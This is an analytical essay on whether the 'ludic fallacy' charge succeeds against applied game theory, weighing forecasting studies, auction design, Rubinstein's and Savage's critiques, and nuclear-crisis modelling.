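In a 2002 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide. He described six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by artists. Game theorists forecast the decisions, as did a second group using unaided judgement. A third group acted out the disputes in the roles of the parties, and Green treated their decisions as forecasts.

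| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

One objection in the commentaries the journal printed with the article was that Green had tested game theorists rather than game theory. Someone who knows the theory can still answer without building a model, and by O'Neill's test a forecast made without a model isn't an application of game theory. This is a good objection, but it does little to reassure a government that wants to hire a game theorist.

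Each average covers only six conflicts, so a single conflict could shift it by up to 17 points. That could account for all of the game theorists' 9-point lead over unaided judgement, but not all of role-play's 27-point lead over the game theorists. Green's 2005 follow-up added two more conflicts and found the game theorists barely ahead of the unaided judges, with role-play still far in front.

Role-play resembles the wargames that RAND kept separate from game theory. People arguing with each other can come up with offers and grievances that no analyst had listed, which probably explains much of role-play's advantage.

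### "Ninety per cent accurate"

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used formal models to predict political decisions for the CIA and private clients since the early 1980s, with a reported accuracy of about 90 per cent. In his best-known forecast, published in 1984, he named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely leaders of Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

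Experts on the country give the model three numbers for each interested group: the outcome it wants, how much influence it has, and how much it cares. The model multiplies influence by concern to get the group's weight. It finds the position with half of the total weight on either side, then works out which groups would gain by pressing others to change their positions.

A made-up case shows how much the forecast depends on the experts' estimates. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trade unions want 10, the ruling party 40 and the army 90, and their weights are 40, 25 and 35. The middle of the total weight falls within the ruling party's share, so the starting forecast is 40. If the experts double their estimate of how much the army cares, its weight becomes 70 and the starting forecast moves to 90.

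The 90 per cent figure comes largely from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who had worked with the model and so was not a neutral judge. Feder reported that the agency's conventional forecasts were also right about 90 per cent of the time. The model was more precise, hitting what he called the bull's-eye about twice as often. That is a real achievement if his scoring was fair, because the model's inputs came from the same kind of analyst. But the 90 per cent figure alone doesn't show the value of game theory, because ordinary analysis matched it.

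*The European Union Decides*, an academic project published in 2006, compared models more openly. Its researchers asked experts about the positions of governments and EU institutions on 66 legislative proposals, then tested several models on the same data, including one descended from Bueno de Mesquita's. A simple weighted average of the positions did at least as well as the more elaborate models. In the invented country, that average rises from 45.5 to 57 after the revision, so it is also less sensitive to one mistaken input. These results suggest that much of these forecasts' success comes from asking experts the right questions and combining their answers consistently.

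### Walt and his critics

Walt's *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) criticized formal models in the study of war and security more broadly. Walt accepted that mathematics makes an argument precise and exposes contradictions, but he judged that recent formal work had produced few new hypotheses and had not carefully tested most of them. He contrasted it with the work of Schelling's generation, who used simple tables as illustrations. Schelling had warned against treating strategy as a branch of mathematics.

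Walt also feared that academic departments would come to treat technical skill as a sign of competence and push out scholars who worked in other ways. His article concentrates on prominent formal work and, as he says, does not compare it with other methods. It therefore can't show that historians or area specialists have tested their theories any better.

The journal *International Security* printed replies later that year. Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that logical consistency has to come first, because an inconsistent theory can't be tested properly. Zagare made a similar point in "All Mortis, No Rigor". Robert Powell defended modelling as a continuing process in which researchers use evidence to find the faults in one model and then develop the next.

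Consistency matters, as Zagare's criticism of Schelling showed, but it isn't enough for prediction. Zagare's own retaliation game is consistent and still allows both war and peace, so a forecaster using it would need another reason to expect peace. Walt's complaint about testing was stronger than the replies to it.

### How much is left to explain?

A theory may predict badly because it is a poor theory or because people are hard to predict. To tell which, researchers train a flexible machine learning program on many human choices, then use its accuracy on new games to estimate how predictable people are.

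Suppose random guessing gets 50 per cent of choices wrong, an equilibrium model 40 per cent and the trained program 25 per cent. The equilibrium model removes 10 of the 25 points of error known to be removable, so its "completeness" is 40 per cent. Drew Fudenberg and his colleagues proposed this measure.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. Players had no chance to learn from earlier rounds. A neural network predicted their choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour, including behavioural models that allow for mistakes and limited foresight. People therefore depart from those theories in partly predictable ways.

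Zhu and colleagues then modified the network into a model that people can interpret. It indicated that players' ability to choose well and to reason about the other player's choices varied with the complexity of the payoff table. So a single value of *λ*, the number the Coast Guard's planners used for how closely attackers optimise, is unlikely to suit every game, even for the same person.

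## Does the charge of ludic fallacy succeed against applied game theory?

When people don't play as a model predicts, that counts against only one of the five assumptions, that players behave as the model assumes. The argument built from Taleb's work is broader, because it holds that a solved game is a poor guide if any one of the five is false in a way that matters. Some of the best support for this argument comes from professional researchers of games and decisions.

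### A game theorist who distrusts the advice

Ariel Rubinstein goes further than Taleb, who admires him for claiming no direct practical use for his theoretical knowledge. Rubinstein told Sophie Roell, in *The best books on Game Theory*, that he had never seen a game theorist use the theory to give more useful advice than a layman could. He thinks the public confuses the theory with the theorists, some of whom are brilliant, practical people who would give good advice anyway. He believes models are only fables, and if so, no one can use them to decide what to do tomorrow. He also compares game theory to logic, which a good judge doesn't need to know.

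In the game theory chapter of *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein (2012) writes that he knows some of the designers of the American radio auctions, and believes they relied on basic intuitions and trials with people instead of sophisticated models. He is right that nobody had a model of the whole auction. But game theorists train some of those intuitions, such as the one behind the activity rule.

One of Rubinstein's own experiments suggests that "never" is too strong. Four boxes stand in a line, marked A, B, A and A. One player hides a treasure in a box, and the other opens one box to look for it. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with probability 1/4, so the seeker finds the treasure a quarter of the time. Rubinstein randomly assigned 3,500 students to the two roles.

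| Share choosing each box | First (A) | Second (B) | Third (A) | Fourth (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 17% | 25% | 35% | 23% |
| Seekers | 11% | 27% | 47% | 15% |

As a prediction, equal odds fail badly. A hider who had seen the survey could use the first box and keep the treasure 89 per cent of the time, as Rubinstein points out, instead of 75 per cent. But suppose these hiders and seekers meet at random. The chance that a seeker finds the treasure is then

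0.17 × 0.11 + 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.35 × 0.47 + 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 28.5%.

A hider who followed the equilibrium advice and chose each hiding place with equal odds would lose the treasure only 25 per cent of the time, which is less often than the average layman would. But a seeker who followed it would find the treasure less often than the students did. Both hiders and seekers would do better using the survey than the theory until their opponent read the survey too, whereas equal odds protect a hider whatever the seeker has read.

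Boston's schools are a second counterexample, because the theorists' rules made an honest list safe, which no amount of local advice had done.

Rubinstein is more persuasive about what models leave out. In an essay on Chekhov's story "The Ninny", Rubinstein (2025) imagines an employer who consults a book on game theory before cutting his governess's wages. He has 17 excuses, each of which he can use to cut her wages by one rouble. If she refuses a cut, she leaves with the wage she has accepted so far. He would then suffer a loss worth 100 roubles, and he believes hers would be worth 8.5.

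He reasons backwards. With eight excuses left, accepting every cut would cost her 8 roubles, which is less than 8.5, so she will accept. With nine left, accepting them all would cost her 9 and she would rather leave, so he should stop there. Starting from 17, he can safely make eight cuts. With 18 he could make none, because she would foresee nine cuts and refuse the first. But when he asks for the first rouble, she refuses and shows him a suitcase she had already packed.

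Rubinstein made the story up, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It does show how a precise answer can depend on a number the employer had no good way of knowing. His algebra was correct, but the figure of 8.5 was presumably wrong.

### Small worlds

Savage's theory of rational choice concerns one person facing uncertain events. His standard example, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two possible states of the egg give six results, and the cook can compare all of them before choosing.

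Savage summed up this approach as "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require people to choose one detailed plan for the rest of their lives, covering everything that might happen, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought even planning a picnic or playing chess this way was beyond human power. The alternative is to cross each bridge when you come to it, considering only a problem small enough to examine fully. Savage could give no rule for choosing these small worlds, and believed the choice might depend on judgement and experience. People can therefore use a theorem to find the best act in a small world, but somebody must first decide that this small world is a fair substitute for the large one.

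In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that economists have forgotten the restriction. He compares them to people who apply flat geometry to a round earth. In a field, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees as closely as anyone can measure, so a surveyor who had measured only fields would have no warning that flat geometry fails over larger distances. A triangle that joins the North Pole to two points a quarter of the way round the equator from each other has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

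Binmore, a game theorist, exempts his own subject in a footnote because a game is a small world "almost by definition". The payoff table is a small world, but the situation it describes need not be. His earlier paper *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007) defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. The convoy's staff can't do that with a channel missing from their chart, even if they examine every cell of their table.

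Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast designing a soup can that uses as little tin as possible with designing a flight control system. Geometry can prove which shape of can uses the least tin, but no one can prove that a flight control system is optimal, because the conditions in which the aircraft will fly are too complex and uncertain to specify. A convoy game has an exact solution, as the soup can problem does, even when the real problem is more like designing flight controls.

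### When nobody can list the outcomes

Kay and King, in *Radical Uncertainty*, argue that most situations involve uncertainty that can't be resolved with probabilities, because people don't understand well enough what will determine the outcome. John Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, explains this by distinguishing puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a complete description and one correct answer. In a mystery, the list of options may be incomplete, and people may still disagree afterwards about what the right choice was. One of Kay's examples is Barack Obama's decision to order the raid on Osama bin Laden. The raid succeeded and Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue hostages from Iran failed, but Kay points out that Obama may have been lucky and Carter unlucky.

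Kay gives three sources of radical uncertainty. The question may be vague, people may be unable to list the possible outcomes, and the process may change as people react to their beliefs about it. In an example of the third, lenders used past data to predict mortgage defaults, and their confidence in the data led them to lend to different kinds of borrowers, whom the data did not describe.

The first two problems affect game models as much as any other models, but game theory was built to handle the third. An equilibrium is a forecast that gives nobody a reason to change course after hearing it, which is why the equal odds in the treasure game still hold after they are published, while the survey's advice does not. Kay also accepts that models can usefully illustrate scenarios and show how much depends on an assumption, but he rejects using them to forecast human behaviour in business and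 economics.

Savage thought people could complete any list by adding "something else". In a discussion that the website Error Statistics reproduces, he admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be especially vague. The difficulty is greater for a game because a new move also needs payoffs. The convoy's staff could add a third column to their table and label it "raider does something else", but they would have no payoffs to put in it.

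### Myerson's sequence of models

Myerson would answer such complaints with his sequence of simple models, each adding one or two missing factors. He also names three limits: people may not act rationally, they may not all know the same model, and a game may have several equilibria. In the last case, he thinks culture often determines which equilibrium people expect and therefore play.

He defends the assumption of rational players partly by asking what would replace it. Suppose an auctioneer who used to charge winners their own sealed bids starts charging them the second-highest bid instead. Bidders still type a number on the same kind of paper, so a theory in which people react to what they perceive would predict almost no change. A theory in which they consider consequences predicts that they will bid more, since a higher bid no longer raises the price they pay. This is a good argument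 for using game theory to design rules, because a designer always needs to know what a change in the rules will do.

However, adding factors one at a time can miss how they interact. If a critic names ten missing factors, ten models can each add one, but that leaves 45 pairs to examine. In Plott's auction experiments, the effect of one rule did depend on the others. This approach also can't include a factor that nobody has named.

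### What a simple model would license

The economist Robert Sugden tries to explain how a false model can support a claim about the real world. He treats models as credible worlds, which are imaginary but could have been real. One of his examples is Schelling's model of segregation, whose inhabitants live on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Even when they would happily live in a mixed area, their moves can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. People who find this city believable can infer that real cities might divide in the same way. The University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes Sugden's condition that a credible model's assumptions must fit both each other and what people know about real causes.

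A credible world gives a researcher good reason to look for mild preferences at work in a real city, but it doesn't show that they are at work there or how strong they are. In *Sugden on Economic Models*, Hoyningen-Huene (2018) questions the step from the imaginary world to the real one. Alexandrova and Northcott object that people judge credibility by what they already know, so such judgments can't teach them much more. For example, staff who have never heard of the coastal channel would find a world with two routes credible.

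The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's account would go further and justify acting on a model even though most of its assumptions are false. As Alexandrova and Northcott explain it, a model can reveal a capacity, meaning a tendency that a thing keeps from one setting to another. For example, two negative charges repel each other even when something else holds them still. If open bidding has a capacity to reduce fear of the winner's curse, a designer can use it in a new auction and then adjust for the other influences there.

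Cartwright's account requires capacities to be stable. Suppose one rule raises an auction's revenue by 5 and another raises it by 3. If the effects are stable, a designer who uses both can expect a gain of 8. If the rules interfere with each other, the gain could be 2, or revenue could fall, and the designer could not predict this from the separate models. Plott's team had found interference of this kind, so the FCC's designers could not assume stability. Alexandrova and Northcott's view, that models supply hypotheses for designers to complete and test, fits that case better.

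### Who writes the rules

In *What's wrong with game theory* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, traces the problem to the word "strategy". Chess, poker and auctions have rules that set out what each player can do and when. Most economic situations have no such rules, so the modeller has to make up the list of strategies, and a different list gives a different equilibrium.

A standard textbook case shows how much the result can depend on which moves the model allows. Two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each firm chooses how much to produce, the equilibrium is 4 units each, at a price of 4 and a profit of 16 per firm. If the same firms choose prices instead, and the same customers buy from the cheaper one, each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price reaches zero and neither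 makes a profit.

The best answer to the charge of ludic fallacy is that the designer of a game can make its list of possible moves complete by deciding which moves to allow. The FCC's auction software accepted certain bids and rejected all others, so the list of possible bids was complete. A convoy commander cannot restrict a raider to two routes in this way.

Applied game theory works only inside the institution it designs. Swiss phone companies formed joint ventures before the bidding started, and NextWave kept its American licences by going bankrupt. Newcastle's students and consultants agreed privately to rank each other first. US West stayed within the rules, but used the last digits of its bids to send a threat that nobody had planned for. When designers responded by requiring larger deposits or limiting the amounts firms could bid, they were mostly closing loopholes that somebody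 had already found.

Matching theory handles part of this problem in advance, because its definition of stability accounts for people who are free to leave a match. It left out hospitals that hold back kidney patients and residents who sue, but it shows that game theorists don't have to assume everyone will obey the rules.

### Tests, judgement and disasters

Designers can also test their work. The FCC's advisers paid students to try to break the auction software, which probably exposed more faults than any theorist would have thought of. But tests of bidding software don't show what a bankruptcy court will decide. Experiments can mislead even about the bidding. In Germany, experimental subjects competed hard for blocks of spectrum that the real firms quietly shared.

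After a surprise, a modeller can revise the list of possibilities, but has little basis for giving the new ones probabilities. Binmore suggests using ranges instead. Suppose an urn holds 30 balls, of which 10 are red and the other 20 are black or white in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, but the chance of drawing white could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Binmore would treat newly discovered possibilities like the white balls, and judge gambles by some average of the two ends of the range. This is more honest than inventing an exact number, but it doesn't protect anyone from losses caused by the surprise itself.

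A defender of models can reply that unaided judgement leaves things out as well. Before the airport police in Los Angeles used a game model, they moved their checkpoint in a fixed order that anybody could have learned. Sam Savage, Leonard's son, develops this reply in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He agrees that modelling economies and cyber-attacks on dice is naive, but thinks it is also a mistake to model real life without understanding dice. He calls this second mistake the "Ludic Fallacy Fallacy". He compares small models to paper aeroplanes, which teach people about real aerodynamic forces, while an airliner made of plastic blocks looks more realistic but doesn't fly.

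Sam Savage also recalls learning to fly a glider. He kept his eyes on the instruments and couldn't control the plane until his instructor made him look out of the window. Forced to choose, he would take the window over the instruments, but he would rather have both. That seems right, and it is a fair answer to anyone who takes Kay and King's book as permission to tell stories instead of doing calculations.

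His best evidence, though, also supports the other side. Somebody once asked William Perry, a mathematician who became US defence secretary, whether he had ever built a mathematical model to solve a difficult problem at the Pentagon. Perry said no, because there was never enough time or data, but added that his training made him think about things differently. Rubinstein could accept all of this, because it supports studying models but not following their solutions.

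The hardest case for a defender of applied game theory is a disaster that outweighs all the gains a model has produced. Suppose using a convoy model saves two thirds of a ship per crossing, and a disaster missing from the model would do as much damage as losing 1,000 ships. If the disaster is equally likely and equally damaging with or without the model, it doesn't affect whether the staff should use the model. The same objection applies to Taleb's casino story, since the tiger would presumably have attacked whether or not the casino had studied gambling.

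The model does harm if relying on it makes the disaster more likely, perhaps because the staff trust it enough to send away their reserve escorts. The increase needed to cancel the gain is

(2/3) ÷ 1,000 = 1/1,500 per crossing.

Nobody would notice such a small change. Over 100 crossings, there is a 94 per cent chance that it causes no disaster, and the staff would report that the model had saved about 67 ships. A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety when one loss could be this large. But a critic who relies on this argument has to explain how the model makes a disaster more likely or more severe.

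### Who commits the fallacy?

The ludic fallacy would be a mistake in reasoning: inferring that a move is best in reality simply because it is best in the model. Someone who adds the condition that the model must be close enough to reality does not make this mistake, though they may be wrong about how close it is. The FCC's designers made plenty of errors, but they avoided this one because they knew how far their models were from the real auction.

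A good test of whether a model's user has avoided the ludic fallacy is whether they have done something that makes sense only if the model might be wrong, such as setting a minimum price, running a trial or asking a local pilot about other channels. Admitting that the model is incomplete isn't enough if it doesn't change what they do. A commander who says that all models are wrong, and then sends away the reserve escorts because they had no use in the model, is as open to the charge as one who never considered that the model might be wrong.

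The Swiss government came close to failing this test in 2000. It copied Britain's open auction but let bidders form joint ventures, and it rejected its advisers' proposal for a high minimum price, which would have protected it when only four firms were left to bid for the four licences. Although it was copying another country's success rather than a solved game, it made the same kind of mistake, because it relied on the auction without securing the competition that had made it work in Britain.

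Warnings can also get lost between the person who builds a model and the person who uses it. In February 2006, during a political crisis in Thailand, Rubinstein stressed in a public lecture in Bangkok that game theory was not relevant to practical questions. The next day, a newspaper reported the lecture under the headline "Time to go to the polls, game theory says". He suspects that the language of game theory encourages people to think they understand more than they do. If so, theorists who know the limits of their models can't assume that their clients know them too.

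### An auction and a nuclear crisis

The five assumptions hold to very different degrees in a spectrum auction and a nuclear crisis.

| Assumption | Spectrum auction | Nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All moves are listed | Yes for bids, no for what firms do outside the auction | No |
| Payoffs are known | No | No |
| Rules stay fixed | Mostly, during any one sale | No |
| Players behave as the model says | Partly | Doubtful |
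| No large loss comes from outside the model | Mostly, because the losses are money and delay | No |

Of the five assumptions, the assumption of fixed rules holds best in the auction. Software and law enforce the rules, sometimes even against the government that wrote them, as Switzerland found when it tried to change its auction at the last minute. The assumption of known payoffs is plainly false. Many auction models assume that the values bidders place on licences follow a particular statistical pattern, and Alexandrova and Northcott note that designers could not check this because companies keep their valuations secret.

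However, a false assumption harms only the conclusions that depend on it. In a second-price auction for a single licence, a bidder has no reason to misreport its value, whatever the other bidders' values are. Where the FCC's designers were unsure how bidders would behave, they added rules to push bidders towards an efficient result, and tested whether this worked. The model still leaves out bankruptcy and mergers. These can be expensive and have left licences idle for years, but a government can usually sell a licence again.

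In a nuclear crisis, it isn't clear which game the players are in. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to think that such crises share an underlying logic but disagree about what it is. Schelling treated them as chicken, or a contest in taking risks, while Zagare preferred a version of the prisoner's dilemma. These games differ in their payoffs and moves, and there is no rulebook to settle which one applies.

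It can also be unclear who the players are. A payoff table for the Cuban missile crisis might list Kennedy and Khrushchev. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) considers how failures within large organisations could have led to a nuclear war that neither leader intended, since many layers of both militaries could affect events. On 27 October 1962, for instance, Soviet officers in Cuba had an American U-2 spy plane shot down without Moscow's approval. A modeller can treat such actions as chance events, as Schelling did with his probability of an irrational attack, but then has to guess how likely they are.

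Small errors in that guess can reverse the advice. In the earlier Berlin example, any risk of war below 5 per cent was worth taking to save the city. If the United States believed the risk was 3 per cent when it was really 6, it would have done better to give up the city. No government can measure the risk of war precisely enough to tell 3 per cent from 6, or rerun the crisis to find out. In a chapter on deterrence as a complex system, Toton considers it still undetermined whether formal models will be useful in practice when several states have nuclear weapons.

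Some conclusions depend much less on the numbers. In Schelling's surprise-attack game, making missiles harder to destroy reduces the gain from striking first, however much a successful attack would be worth, but how much protection is enough does depend on that value. A government could therefore reasonably use the model to justify protecting its missiles, but not to calculate a safe level of risk.

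### How far the objection reaches

The charge fails against applied game theory as a whole, because some conclusions do not depend on the false assumptions and some institutions make the other assumptions nearly true. How much of the charge remains depends on what people use the model for.

The objection is strongest when game theory is used to predict behaviour. An equilibrium forecast usually needs the right moves, roughly the right payoffs and players who respond to them as the model assumes. Penalty kicks meet these conditions, and the forecast is good. In international crises, which don't meet them, a forecaster who has only an equilibrium to go on should put little weight on it. Evidence from comparable cases can justify more confidence, but much of that confidence then comes from the evidence rather than the equilibrium.

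When game theory is used to advise a player, the objection succeeds against exact advice if the payoffs are guesses and one mistake could be ruinous. It is weaker against advice that limits a player's losses in a repeated contest, such as scheduling patrols. That advice doesn't require the opponent to be clever or even sane, but the list of targets must be complete and their values about right. Police should therefore spend more effort checking the targets and values than refining the schedule.

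*Designing rules.* Rule designers can answer the objection best because they can enforce a list of moves, test it, and repair it after the first evasion. They can sometimes choose rules that work without knowing anybody's payoffs. The objection still applies to what participants do outside the rules, which is a reason to demand deposits and minimum prices and to ask lawyers as well as theorists how a participant might escape. But the objection doesn't justify choosing rules without theory, since rules chosen by habit or lobbying also have gaps.

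The objection has little force when game theory only supplies concepts. Someone who uses the prisoner's dilemma just to ask whether both sides would gain from an agreement is not relying on a solved game. Rubinstein, the most sceptical of the game theorists who side with the objection, allows this use. But concepts can mislead in a way that is harder to catch. An official can call a bombing campaign a "signal" without writing down any assumptions for others to check, whereas anyone who draws up a payoff table has to write down what each side can do and what it wants, so a critic can point out what is missing.
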